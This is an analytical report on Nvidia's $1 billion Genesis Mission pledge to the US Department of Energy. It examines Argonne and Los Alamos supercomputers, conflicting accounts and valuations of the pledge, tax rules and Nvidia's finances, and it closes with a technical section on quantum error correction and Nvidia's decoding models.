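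The $1.2 billion could not buy all of Solstice's GPUs, which would cost $3 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, excluding the building, network and power. The companies must therefore contribute a great deal, or the department must find more money later. Even the $1.2 billion was uncertain in June 2026, when the House of Representatives' energy spending bill included no money for the office, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

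The partners announced Solstice without saying who would own it. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who keeps detailed notes on supercomputers, thinks Equinox will be an Oracle "dedicated region", like Lux, meaning that Oracle installs and runs its own cloud equipment on a customer's premises. Oracle would then probably own Equinox, but this is Lockwood's inference and may not hold for Solstice. He found it unclear who was paying for Solstice.

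The partners say scientists from Argonne and elsewhere in the country will train and run AI models on the machines for open research. NVIDIA adds that Solstice will include "industry investments and use cases", so companies will presumably run some of their own work there. The announcement did not say how much computing time those companies would get. If they got half, researchers would still have the equivalent of 50,000 GPUs, but the department would also be hosting a commercial data centre of the same size, and the public would need to know who paid for the electricity.

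### Where the new systems stand

Lux, the first machine to open under the new model, entered the TOP500 at number 14 in November 2026. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) called it the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live.

Equinox, which Nvidia had expected in the first half of 2026, is behind schedule. In the middle of that year, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages", and a Department of Energy page on Argonne's part in the Genesis Mission placed them in early development. Wright and Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, said at a conference in May, though, that workers were setting up Equinox (gentic.news). By the same account, Solstice will now have 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs instead of Blackwells. The newer chip should make Solstice faster but may also delay it.

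Such delays are common with machines of this size. Argonne's Aurora was first due in 2018 and arrived in 2023, after Intel abandoned the original chip. Still, unlike Nvidia's $1 billion pledge, Equinox had a named site, a chip count and a date.

| System | Laboratory | Nvidia hardware | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doudna | Berkeley | Vera Rubin chips | Entering delivery in the 2027 fiscal year |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Blackwell GPUs | Missed its date of early 2026; setup reportedly under way in May 2026 |
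| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 GPUs, now reportedly Vera Rubin | In planning in mid-2026 |
| Tara, Minerva and Janus | Argonne | Number of chips not announced | Argonne was deploying them in October 2025 |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Vera Rubin chips | Due in late 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Vera Rubin chips | Due by 2028 |

The dates for Los Alamos look firmer. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, expects to fully deploy Mission and Vision in 2027 and 2028. NNSA (2026) also said that a first server with Nvidia's new Vera processor would reach the laboratory that summer for testing.

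### The Genesis Mission agreement

In December 2025 Nvidia and the Energy Department signed a memorandum of understanding, a usually non-binding statement of what two parties intend to do together. It covers AI for manufacturing and supply chains, open-source AI, robotics, nuclear fission, fusion, quantum computing, and digital twins, which are computer models of particular machines that engineers update with data from those machines. Nvidia also named other possible subjects, including geothermal energy and environmental cleanup, but gave no sums of money or deadlines.

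The memorandum and the October 2026 pledge both cover quantum computing and energy, so some of the $1 billion may pay for work that Nvidia and the department already meant to do. That spending could be worthwhile, since the memorandum had no budget of its own.

### What Nvidia sold, developed and gave

Sales make up by far the largest part of this record. Titan, Summit, Sierra, Perlmutter and Venado were all purchases, and so are Doudna, Mission and Vision. Nvidia often sold its chips to the machine's builder, such as Cray, IBM or HPE, rather than serving as the laboratory's main contractor. Argonne said it was working with Nvidia "to acquire" Tara, which also sounds like a purchase, but it said only that Minerva and Janus had "support" from Nvidia and other companies.

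Joint development is harder to value because both sides paid and both gained. Nvidia's engineers helped adapt scientific codes for Titan, which made the machine more useful and gave the company's chips more programs to run. Nvidia and Los Alamos have worked together for years on processors, because many of the laboratory's simulations spend more time waiting for data from memory than doing arithmetic. Galen Shipman, who leads the design of advanced systems there, credits the focus on such needs with significant gains on the most difficult programs. The resulting processor suits the laboratory's work, and Nvidia can also sell it to other customers.

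Outright gifts to the laboratories are much harder to find. Nvidia's best-documented gifts have instead gone to open AI models for science and to the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives academics access to computing. Solstice could be the largest contribution if Nvidia pays for a substantial part of it. But if Nvidia receives computing time in return for supplying chips, it has made an investment, and only the capacity it leaves to public researchers free of charge would count as a gift.

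## Working out what was promised and how much is new

Sources describe Nvidia's $1 billion in at least three ways. The company announced it on October 8 as support for three uses. On the same day, the White House counted the sum as tools and credits for the Genesis Mission Consortium. On December 2, Nvidia published a blog post in which Darío Gil, the Genesis Mission's director, and Nvidia's Ian Buck looked back on the programme's first year. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* summarises the post and dates the commitment to July.

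| Account | Form | Recipient | Period | Date of pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's announcement, as 杨 reports it | Access to computing, more investment in quantum computing, and support of an unstated kind | Universities, the quantum field, and cloud providers that serve the government | Five years | October 8, 2026 |
| White House count, as Wilkinson reports it | AI tools and compute credits | Genesis Mission Consortium | Not given | October 8, 2026 |
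| Nvidia's December post, as EconoTimes reports it | Computing resources, staff and expertise | Not given | Five years | July 2026 |

### July or October

Nvidia almost certainly made one pledge, not two. The amount and the period are the same in both months, and the programme's total is too small to include a second $1 billion. According to EconoTimes, 70 partners including Nvidia have committed $2.5 billion. The eleven companies on the October list account for $2.4 billion of that, with Nvidia's $1 billion counted once. Counting it twice would bring the total to at least $3.4 billion.

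The July date is harder to explain. On July 22 the Department of Energy (2026) put its partners' combined support at "more than $800 million", without naming any company. That would be an odd way to describe a total that included $1 billion from one partner. A mix-up is the most likely explanation. July was the month of the first Genesis Mission Summit, the first 278 projects and the first partner total, so someone summing up the year could easily have put Nvidia's pledge there too. EconoTimes doesn't attribute the date to Buck or anyone else, so the reporter may have made the mistake. Nvidia might also have agreed to the full sum too late for the department to include it, or the department might have counted only the first year of a five-year promise.

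### How much of the partner money was new in October

The partner totals raise a similar problem.

| Date | Total | Partners | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | More than $800 million | Consortium members | Computing and credits, AI models, cloud infrastructure, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding |
| October 8 | $2.4 billion | 11 companies | AI tools and compute credits |
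| December 2 | $2.5 billion | 70 partners | Computing resources, access to AI models and other support |

The October and December figures are broadly consistent. If the eleven companies are among the 70 partners, the other 59 have promised a total of about $100 million, an average of $1.7 million each.

If the October pledges had all been additional to the July ones, the total by December would have been at least $3.2 billion, but it was $2.5 billion. Partners may have withdrawn about $700 million of support, or Nvidia may have counted differently from the government. If neither happened, about $700 million of what the White House announced in October was already in the July total, and the new commitments came to at most $1.7 billion.

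Most of the July money must then have come from the eleven companies, since the 59 smaller partners promised so little. Nvidia may have pledged a smaller sum in July and later raised it to $1 billion. That would also explain why the December account mentions July. But the other ten companies pledged $1.4 billion in October, enough to cover the whole overlap without Nvidia. The $1 billion could therefore be entirely new in October, or several hundred million dollars of it could date from July. The department could settle this by publishing its July list.

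### Earlier work that may count towards the total

Nvidia could also be counting work it had announced before July, most importantly Equinox and Solstice, the two supercomputers planned for Argonne. Nvidia's third use for the pledge is support for cloud providers that serve government needs, and its partner at Argonne is Oracle, a cloud provider serving the Energy Department. At the price of $30,000 per GPU assumed earlier, the 10,000 chips in Equinox would use up $300 million of the pledge, and a third of Solstice alone would use up all of it. None of the three accounts connects the pledge with these machines or rules out a connection. If the pledge does include them, scientists would still get the computers, but Nvidia had already promised them in October 2025.

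The Genesis Mission's research grants are another possibility. Buck said that Nvidia is involved in more than 170 first-phase projects and all 14 of what EconoTimes calls second-phase challenges. If those 14 are the Phase II awards, about 283 of the programme's 297 projects are in Phase I and Nvidia is taking part in some 60% of them, though "involved" could mean anything from providing a full-time engineer to providing a software licence. If Nvidia counts its staff's time on these projects towards the pledge, it has already begun to deliver it, but it would also be counting work it agreed to when the teams applied for their grants, months before the summit.

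### What form the help might take

The October descriptions are hard to reconcile, since an investment in quantum computing is neither an AI tool nor a compute credit. The December description is broader because it includes staff and expertise. Two remarks in the same post suggest how Nvidia may be using those words.

Buck said that Nvidia's researchers are building open models to help correct errors in quantum computers and detect qubits, the basic units of quantum computing. If Nvidia counts this work as investment in the field, it can meet part of its pledge by paying its own employees. Gil estimated that, to keep costs down, the national laboratories would have to rely on open models hosted by outside providers for about three-quarters of the tokens their 40,000 scientists and engineers use. Tokens are the pieces of text or other data that an AI model processes. A cloud company that runs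 such models for the laboratories on Nvidia's chips would be a natural recipient under the third use.

Read this way, the three accounts describe roughly the same thing: universities get computing, the quantum field gets models and researchers' time, and cloud providers get equipment or engineering help. Very little of it would be cash. A physicist hoping for a grant to buy lasers would be disappointed, but one whose experiment produces more error data than existing software can handle might benefit.

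This reading depends on a second-hand summary, and Nvidia may mean something else. 杨 writes that Nvidia will increase its investment in American quantum computing, which could also mean buying shares in start-ups. The Energy Department's July total also included some "direct funding" from partners, so a cash component would have a precedent in the programme.

### What the wording binds Nvidia to

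A contract sets out what each side owes, and either side can sue if the other breaks it. The laboratories buy their supercomputers under contracts, which is why Oak Ridge could insist on repairs to Titan. The accounts of the October pledge don't mention a buyer, a product, a delivery date or anything else that points to a contract.

A promise to make a gift is much harder to enforce. American courts have generally declined to enforce such promises because the recipient gives nothing in return, but they make exceptions, particularly for charities and for people who reasonably acted on the promise. A university that wired a machine room because a donor had promised it servers might have a case. But it would have to show that the promise was made to that university, and the accounts of Nvidia's pledge do not name any university.

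Once Nvidia signed an agreement to buy shares in a quantum start-up, it would be legally obliged to invest, but it would own something of value in return. If it paid $100 million for the shares and later sold them for $150 million, the start-up would have had its funding and Nvidia would have made a $50 million profit. The investment might do as much for the field as a $100 million grant, but Nvidia would have made money instead of giving it away. A pledge that combines grants and investments in one total doesn't show this large difference in generosity.

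The memorandum Nvidia signed in December 2025 was a statement of intent, which announced a direction before the terms were settled. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists it with 23 others. Seven of the eleven companies on the October list had signed one: Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon Web Services and Armada. The other four were not among the 24, and 17 organisations that had signed, including Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, are not on the October list. Signing a memorandum evidently did not oblige anyone to make a pledge in October.

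The memorandums came with one condition that could matter for Nvidia's contribution. The department said any products made for the Genesis Mission will be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should not depend on one maker's chips. An AI model that Nvidia develops for the programme should therefore also run on AMD's hardware. It is unclear whether the condition covers the October pledge, and it could hardly apply to donated GPUs.

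As published, the pledge is a statement of intent with a dollar value. Nvidia is used to keeping such statements flexible. Its 2025 release about the Argonne machines, for example, ends with a standard legal notice warning investors that plans may change. The Department of Energy also protected itself with its warning to the first 278 projects, but that warning applied only until the department and each team had negotiated an award. After that, the team would have an agreement to rely on.

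Nvidia may have signed something similar, or may do so later. The Consortium is one place to look. The Department of Energy has chosen TechWerx, an intermediary operated by the research organisation RTI International, to run it. If Nvidia and TechWerx agreed on quantities and dates, that part of the pledge would become much firmer.

### How the other companies' terms compare

Amazon Web Services was more specific than Nvidia about nearly everything except the amount. It offered up to $50 million in credits over three years and named the kinds of organisation that could receive them, so a scientist can work out whether to apply and roughly how long the offer will last. But "up to" allows Amazon to give less than $50 million. Reports of Nvidia's pledge don't include that qualifier, so Nvidia should have to deliver the full $1 billion, however it calculates the value.

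The White House used the same phrase, "AI tools and compute credits", for the contributions of AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A laboratory can spend these credits only with the company that issued them. They aren't capital, although Wilkinson describes the companies as investing capital in the Consortium.

The phrase also suits some of the companies better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic charge customers for the tokens their models process, and Google also rents out computers, so each could issue credits against its existing prices. AMD, like Nvidia, mainly sells chips, so it would have to give away hardware or arrange time on machines that other companies run. The difference matters to researchers because a laboratory keeps a donated server after the programme ends but can use credits only once.

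AMD's $500 million, like Nvidia's $1 billion, may include earlier commitments. A year before the summit, AMD had agreed to help provide the Lux and Discovery supercomputers at Oak Ridge, and the White House's wording is broad enough to cover some of that equipment.

### The missing terms

The accounts of Nvidia's pledge leave out five things that a recipient, or anyone checking on the company, would need to know.

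- How will Nvidia split the $1 billion? The three uses have no amounts, and neither do computing, staff time, cash and shares. A pledge with $800 million of computing for universities would be a very different one from a pledge with $800 million of quantum shares.
- When will the help arrive? Nvidia could spread it evenly or deliver most of it in 2030 and 2031. Late delivery would be little use to the present grants, most of which will have ended by then.
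- What prices lie behind the total? Nvidia could value a GPU at what customers pay or at what the chip costs to make, and it must also put some hourly rate on its engineers. The July total was a sum of what the Department of Energy called "reported commitments by consortium members", which suggests that the partners supplied their own valuations.
- Who can apply? Universities are first among Nvidia's uses, yet in July the Consortium consisted of the 17 national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. The department was only then starting to bring in academic institutions, so a rule that limited Nvidia's help to members could shut out many universities.
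- Which earlier commitments count? The answer could change the new part of the pledge by hundreds of millions of dollars, above all if Nvidia includes chips for Equinox or Solstice.

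## Putting a value on donated computing

A gift of computing can have three quite different dollar values. Its list price is what suppliers advertise, its cost is what the donor gives up to provide it, and its worth to a researcher is the least cash the researcher would accept instead. Nvidia hasn't said which prices it used to calculate its $1 billion figure, but how far apart these values could be can be roughly estimated.

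Suppose a university group receives 100,000 hours on the H100, a GPU Nvidia introduced in 2022 that many cloud companies still rent out. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the median advertised rate in mid-October was $3.53 per GPU-hour, across 36 listings from 34 providers. An index of actual transactions at newer cloud companies that specialise in GPUs stood at $2.74. So the gift has a list price of $353,000, but the group could have bought the same hours for about $274,000.

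The gift could cost Nvidia far less if it owned the machines. If a GPU sells for $30,000, as assumed earlier, and Nvidia can have it made for a quarter of that and run it for four years, the chip costs Nvidia about 21 cents an hour. If the GPU and its share of the server and cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds another 11 cents. The chips and electricity for the whole gift would then cost $33,000. The rest of the server, the network, the building and the staff would add to that, but the total would probably still be well below $274,000.

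The value of the hours to the group depends on its plans. If it had been about to buy all 100,000, they are worth the full $274,000. If its project needs only 40,000 and it can't transfer the rest, they are worth at most $110,000. If the project mainly needs a technician, the group might prefer $60,000 in cash to the whole gift.

Donated computing is normally worth no more than its market price to the group that receives it, because the group could buy the same computing with that much cash. It can be worth more when cash can't buy the same thing. In a shortage, a small customer may not be able to get any GPUs, and help from an engineer who knows the chip well may not be for sale.

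### What $200 million a year could rent

At $3 per GPU-hour, a round figure between the two October prices, $200 million would rent about 67 million GPU-hours, enough to run roughly 7,600 GPUs day and night for a year. It would be enough for about 8,300 GPUs at the transaction price and about 6,500 at the advertised price.

Perlmutter at Berkeley has 7,168 older GPUs. If Nvidia gave the whole $1 billion as computing time over five years, it would more than double the computing Perlmutter provides. But a year of the pledge would rent only about a thirteenth as many GPUs as Solstice is supposed to contain, and Solstice's GPUs will be newer than the H100.

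If the money were shared equally among the Genesis Mission's 297 projects, each would get about $673,000 of computing a year, enough to run 26 GPUs continuously. That is about as much as a whole Phase I award, and many of the small Phase I teams could not use that much computing in nine months.

If the donation were hardware instead, $200 million would cover about 6,700 GPUs at $30,000 each. That is fewer than the same money would rent for a year, but the recipients could keep them for several years. They would also have to run them, and on the same assumptions about power, electricity alone would cost about $6.5 million a year. If the $30,000 covers only the chip, somebody must also pay for servers and networks. A national laboratory could manage this, but most university departments may be better off with hours on somebody else's machine, even though they would get fewer of them.

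### What the same sum would cost Nvidia

Gross margin is the share of a company's revenue left after paying to make the goods it sold. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ended October 25, 2026. At that margin, if Nvidia donates hardware and counts it at the price customers pay, $1 billion of hardware would cost the company about $252 million to produce.

The figure will probably rise. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which summarises the company's filing, Nvidia expects a margin of 71 to 72% in the next quarter. At that margin, $1 billion of goods would cost Nvidia $280 million to $290 million. Both margins are averages over everything Nvidia sells, and the margin on a particular GPU may be higher or lower. They also leave out the cost of designing the chips, but Nvidia pays for that whether or not it gives any away.

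The production cost is the right figure only if Nvidia would not otherwise have sold the goods. If customers are waiting for every GPU it can deliver, each one it donates is a lost sale, and the gift costs Nvidia the full $1 billion in revenue. That was close to true for most of the past few years. Nvidia still seems to expect strong demand, since it raised its purchase commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in the weeks before it was published. If that surplus lasts, the cost of donating hardware will fall towards the $250 million end of the range.

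Credits that Nvidia buys from cloud companies would cost it much more than its own hardware. The price of a rented GPU-hour includes the provider's building, electricity, staff and profit, as well as the profit Nvidia has already made on the chip. Nvidia would have to pay all of this in cash. It could negotiate a discount, or buy at the transaction price and count the hours at the advertised price. At October prices, the second option would mean that credits counted as $200 million cost Nvidia about $155 million.

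Some of that money might come back to Nvidia. If a provider spent 40 cents of each dollar on more Nvidia equipment, Nvidia would earn about 30 cents of gross profit, reducing the net cost of the credit to 70 cents. Nvidia would gain this profit only if the provider would not have bought the equipment otherwise. A provider with idle machines would use those instead of buying more.

Staff time is closer to cash, because engineers draw salaries. NVIDIA says it has 19,000 employees in the United States. If 1% of them worked full-time on Genesis Mission projects and the company counted each at an assumed $500,000 a year, their time would come to $95 million a year, almost half the annual pledge. But if NVIDIA would have employed the same people on similar work anyway, their contribution to the pledge would cost it little extra.

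Software is the cheapest thing to give, since another copy costs almost nothing. If a licence for one GPU has a list price of $4,500 a year, licences for 10,000 GPUs would add $225 million to the total over five years, while Nvidia would have to pay only for support. The licences might be worth very little to a laboratory that already gets by with free tools such as CUDA.

| What Nvidia counts as $200 million | Approximate cost to Nvidia |
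|---|---|
| Cash | $200 million |
| Cloud credits, bought at the transaction price and counted at the advertised price | $155 million |
| Its own hardware, counted at the selling price | $50 million if it had no buyer, $200 million in lost revenue if it did |
| Engineers' time | Their pay and expenses, or much less if they would have done the work anyway |
| Software licences | The cost of support |

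### When hardware is a better gift than cash

Hardware can be a better gift than cash because it costs Nvidia so little to make. The company spends about $250 million to make $1 billion of spare hardware. If the recipients would accept 60 cents in cash for each dollar of hardware, the hardware is worth $600 million to them, more than twice as much as the $250 million Nvidia could give them in cash instead.

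For the same cost to the donor, hardware is worth more to recipients than cash if they value a dollar's worth of it at more than it cost to provide. That threshold is about 25 cents for spare GPUs. Groups already queuing for computer time would easily pass it, but a group with no code for GPUs might not. For GPUs that Nvidia could have sold, the threshold is a full dollar, so Nvidia would do better to sell them and donate the money.

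A pledge of spare hardware with a headline value of $1 billion could do more for science than $250 million in cash and still be worth much less than $1 billion.

### Why the delivery date changes the value

Nvidia has five years to deliver, and computing prices can change a lot in that time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold drop.

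If prices fall 13-fold a year, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year. If Nvidia fixes its contribution in dollars and values it at prices at the time of delivery, researchers gain from waiting, because each dollar will buy more. If Nvidia promises a fixed quantity of AI use and values it at 2026 prices, it could meet a large promise in 2030 for almost nothing.

Some scientific computing gets cheaper much more slowly than this. Epoch AI's figure combines the effects of better chips, better software, and models that need fewer calculations to reach the same score. An airflow simulation that runs the same code as last year benefits only from the better chips. Researchers also tend to want the newest models, and the price of using the best model does not necessarily fall when last year's becomes cheap.

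Hardware prices may even rise for a while. AI chips need a lot of fast memory, which is scarce. In December 2026, Android Authority, citing the market researcher IDC, reported that supply agreements and advance orders for AI now take about half of the world's available memory capacity. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in early 2027. This presumably means higher prices. If prices rose 10% above the one assumed here, $1 billion would cover about 30,300 GPUs instead of 33,300, though each of the newer chips would do more work.

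Rental rates can move the other way at the same time, since they depend on how many machines are idle. If the price of a GPU-hour fell from $3 to $2, a $200 million credit would pay for 100 million hours instead of 67 million. But if Nvidia had promised 67 million hours rather than a dollar amount, their market value would fall from $200 million to $133 million.

Waiting is also cheaper for the donor, even when prices stay the same. At 5% interest, paying $200 million at the end of each of the next five years costs as much as paying $866 million today. Paying everything at the end of the fifth year would lower that to $784 million. Scientists, however, benefit from earlier support, because other groups have four more years to build on a result from 2027 than on one from 2031.

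### The tax rule for gifts of scientific equipment

A company that gives away its own products can normally deduct only their cost, not their selling price. Section 170(e)(4) of the US tax code, which Congress added in 1981, lets manufacturers deduct more when they give new scientific equipment to universities and certain nonprofit research organisations. They can deduct the cost plus half of the markup, up to twice the cost.

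If equipment sells for $100 million and costs $25 million to make, the markup is $75 million. Cost plus half the markup is $62.5 million, but the deduction is limited to twice the cost, or $50 million. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a $50 million deduction saves $10.5 million in tax, compared with $5.25 million under the normal rule. The after-tax cost of the gift falls from $19.75 million to $14.5 million.

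The rule comes with several conditions:

- The gift must be physical property from the company's own stock. Compute credits and engineers' time do not qualify, and buying shares in a quantum start-up isn't a gift at all.
- The recipient must be the first user, and must use the equipment almost entirely for research or research training in the physical or biological sciences in the United States.
- The donor must hand it over within two years of finishing it, and the recipient may not sell it or trade it for services.
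- The donor must have constructed or assembled the equipment. For equipment that a company says it constructed, parts from unrelated manufacturers may make up no more than half of the cost.

Nvidia may have trouble meeting the last condition, because it is unclear whether the company counts as the constructor or assembler for tax purposes. Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, other suppliers provide the memory, and contractors assemble most of the servers.

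The special rule would probably save Nvidia nothing unless the company also gives well over $1 billion a year to other causes. Since the start of 2026, under the same tax and spending law that helped to fund the Genesis Mission's platform, corporations have been able to deduct only the part of their annual charitable giving that exceeds 1% of their taxable income. Nvidia's operating income in the two quarters to October was $141 billion. Taxable income is a different measure, but 1% of that half-year figure is already $1.4 billion. If the entire pledge were qualifying equipment, it would produce a deduction of about $100 million a year before applying that threshold.

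Nvidia might still deduct some of its spending, such as the salaries of engineers who work with the laboratories, as an ordinary business expense. Reports of the pledge do not mention tax, and the company has not said whether it plans to use section 170(e)(4). Given these numbers, a tax break is unlikely to be an important reason for the pledge.

### The pledge beside Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 25 was $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier, and its net income was $65.3 billion. On average, the company took about 19 hours to bring in $1 billion in revenue and about 33 hours to earn $1 billion in profit.

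| Measure, at the pace of the latest quarter | Amount per year | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $463 billion | 0.04% |
| Net income | $261 billion | 0.08% |
| Operating expenses | $37 billion | 0.5% |

As a proportion of research spending alone, the share was a little over 1% in the 2026 fiscal year. It is probably smaller now, because operating expenses, which are mostly research and development, have grown by 57% in a year. If the help consists of hardware that costs $50 million a year to make, that cost equals less than one hour of the company's annual revenue.

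Nvidia could therefore afford to pay the entire pledge in cash. In that one quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, about 28 times what it has promised American science over five years.

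## Judging the quantum computing work

Quantum computing is the only field of science among the three uses Nvidia named for its pledge. Nvidia makes ordinary chips, and software that helps others build and run quantum computers, but it doesn't make the quantum computers themselves. How useful its help is depends on what is holding these machines back, which is mainly that they make too many errors.

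### Qubits and why they fail

A bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of both, called a superposition. A group of qubits can be in a combination of every possible string of 0s and 1s, but measuring the group gives only one string. A quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out, so that the measurement probably gives a right one. Researchers know how to do this for certain problems, such as simulating molecules and factoring large numbers.

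Today's machines have only hundreds to thousands of qubits, according to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026). All are fragile. A stray photon or a small change in a magnetic field can carry off information about a qubit's state, which destroys the superposition. The pulses that control the qubits are also never quite accurate.

If one operation in a thousand goes wrong, a calculation with 1,000 operations has a 37% chance of finishing without an error. With 10,000 operations, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Preskill (2026), in *Quantum error correction gets real*, estimates that present machines can run thousands of two-qubit operations and that physicists want machines that can run billions or trillions.

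Ordinary computers can guard against errors by keeping copies of data, but a quantum computer can't copy an unknown state, and measuring a qubit to check it would destroy the superposition. Quantum error correction instead spreads the information in one reliable "logical" qubit over many unreliable "physical" qubits. The machine measures only how neighbouring qubits compare, which gives clues to where errors have occurred without revealing the stored information.

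### The surface code

The standard layout for error correction is the surface code, which grew out of work by the physicist Alexei Kitaev in the 1990s. It arranges data qubits in a square grid with d rows and d columns. Measuring qubits sit between them, and each one checks up to four neighbours and gives a 0 or a 1. A chain of errors changes only the results of the checks at its two ends, so a program called a decoder works out the most likely chains from their end points. The measuring qubits make errors too, so the machine repeats the checks about d times to tell real errors from false alarms.

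A line of d errors right across the grid changes the logical qubit without changing any check. But the decoder already goes wrong when errors fill more than half of such a line, because the shorter chain that would explain the checks is then the false one. For odd d, that takes (d + 1)/2 errors, which leads to the rule

p_L ≈ A × (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where

- p_L is the chance of a logical error in one cycle of checks;
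- p is the chance that an operation on the physical qubits fails;
- p_th is the threshold, the value of p below which a larger grid makes the logical qubit more reliable (about 1% for the surface code);
- d is the distance, which equals the width of the grid in data qubits;
- A is a constant, typically well below 1, that depends on the device and the decoder.

If p/p_th is 0.1 and d is 11, the exponent is 6 and the factor is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The grid has 121 data qubits and 120 measuring qubits, so one logical qubit takes 241 physical ones. For a factor of one in a trillion, d has to rise to 23, which takes 1,057 physical qubits.

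If the physical error rate is half the threshold instead of a tenth, the same 241 qubits give a factor of only one in 64. Google's Willow chip was close to half the threshold in 2024. Its logical error rate fell by slightly more than half each time Google increased d by two, and Google estimated that a logical error rate of one in a million would require 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit.

### Where ordinary chips come in

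Each measuring qubit gives one bit per cycle, so the grid with d = 11 gives 120 bits. At one microsecond a cycle, 100 logical qubits send the decoder 12 gigabits a second. Network links in data centres can carry far more, but the decoder also has to produce results quickly. Some steps in a calculation can't begin until the decoder has processed earlier measurements, and the machine keeps producing new ones while it waits. If the decoder needs two microseconds for each one-microsecond cycle, the wait roughly doubles at every such step, so after 20 steps it is about a million times as long.

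A GPU can work on many parts of the grid at once, which makes it a reasonable choice for decoding, but it has competition. In October 2025 IBM said it had run a decoding algorithm on AMD's reconfigurable chips at ten times the necessary speed. The speed needed also depends on the type of qubit. A cycle typically takes a microsecond with superconducting circuits. With neutral atoms it takes roughly a thousand times as long, which reduces the flow of data to about 12 megabits a second, so those machines would benefit more from a more accurate decoder than from a faster one.

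Calibration is less glamorous but may matter more. Qubit behaviour drifts, so staff have to keep adjusting the frequency and length of the control pulses. If better calibration lowers p by 10%, the logical error rate at d = 11 falls to 53% of its previous value (0.9⁶).

GPUs can also simulate quantum computers, but only small ones. An exact simulation of n qubits generally has to store 2ⁿ numbers. At 16 bytes per number, 30 qubits need about 17 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU, and 50 qubits need about 18 petabytes. Researchers use these simulations to check small circuits (a circuit is the sequence of operations in a quantum program).

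AI models can help design the circuits too. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), models proposed circuits for eight tasks, in fields including chemistry and optimisation, and a separate program checked and scored each proposal. In seven tasks, the search significantly reduced the number of both qubits and Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive three-qubit operations. In the eighth, it found a new design for modular inversion, a calculation from number theory. Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked, reports that some of the improvements were tenfold or more. A smaller circuit lets a smaller or less reliable machine do the same job. Because the search ran on ordinary computers, compute credits could pay for more work like it.

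### Nvidia's tools and their measured results

CUDA-Q is Nvidia's open-source platform for programs that combine quantum processors with GPUs. NVQLink, which the company announced in October 2025, is the hardware that connects them, as PostQuantum explains. According to The AI Track's *NVIDIA Launches Ising Open Models for Quantum Calibration and Error Correction*, Nvidia's AI decoder needs NVQLink to get measurements to a GPU in time. Although the decoder is open, a laboratory may therefore also need Nvidia's equipment to use it on a running machine.

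Nvidia released the decoder in April 2026 as part of Ising, a family of open models. Its announcement, which appears in The Quantum Insider's *NVIDIA Launches Ising, the World’s First Open AI Models* (2026), says the decoding models are up to 2.5 times faster and three times more accurate than PyMatching, the usual open-source decoder. The results that NVIDIA gives for d = 13 and p = 0.3% are more modest:

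| Version of the decoder | Speed compared with PyMatching | Accuracy compared with PyMatching |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Accurate | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |

The threefold gain in accuracy must come from a different test. Both versions are tiny for AI models, with 0.9 million and 1.8 million parameters according to Tom's Hardware, and they do only the early part of decoding. TechInformed reports that in one of Nvidia's benchmarks, the fast version worked with PyMatching rather than replacing it.

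The scaling rule can be used to estimate how much the accurate version helps. With a threshold of 1%, p/p_th in this test is 0.3, so increasing d from 13 to 15 would cut logical errors by a factor of 3.3 but require 112 more physical qubits per logical qubit. If "accuracy" refers to the logical error rate, a decoder that is 1.5 times as accurate provides about a third of that improvement, on a logarithmic scale, without any new qubits. That would be useful to a laboratory, but it would still need hundreds of physical qubits for each logical one.

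Ising also includes a calibration model with 35 billion parameters, which Nvidia built on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It uses plots of measurements to determine how to adjust the machine. Nvidia says that pairing the model with an AI agent cuts calibration from days to hours. Nvidia also reports that the model scores 3.27% better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14.5% better than GPT 5.4. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger general models, so it may no longer lead. Faster calibration gives scientists more hours on the machine, but neither the time saved nor the score measures how far the model lowers p.

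In November Nvidia announced a much larger figure, saying its new decoding algorithm is "up to 13,000x faster" than existing methods. It presents the algorithm as a tool for error-correction research, which often involves decoding huge batches of simulated errors. A GPU can work on many of these at the same time. If Nvidia measured the speedup on batches, the algorithm could greatly speed up the study of new codes, but the figure would be little evidence of how quickly it can decode errors from a running quantum computer.

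### The Fermilab result

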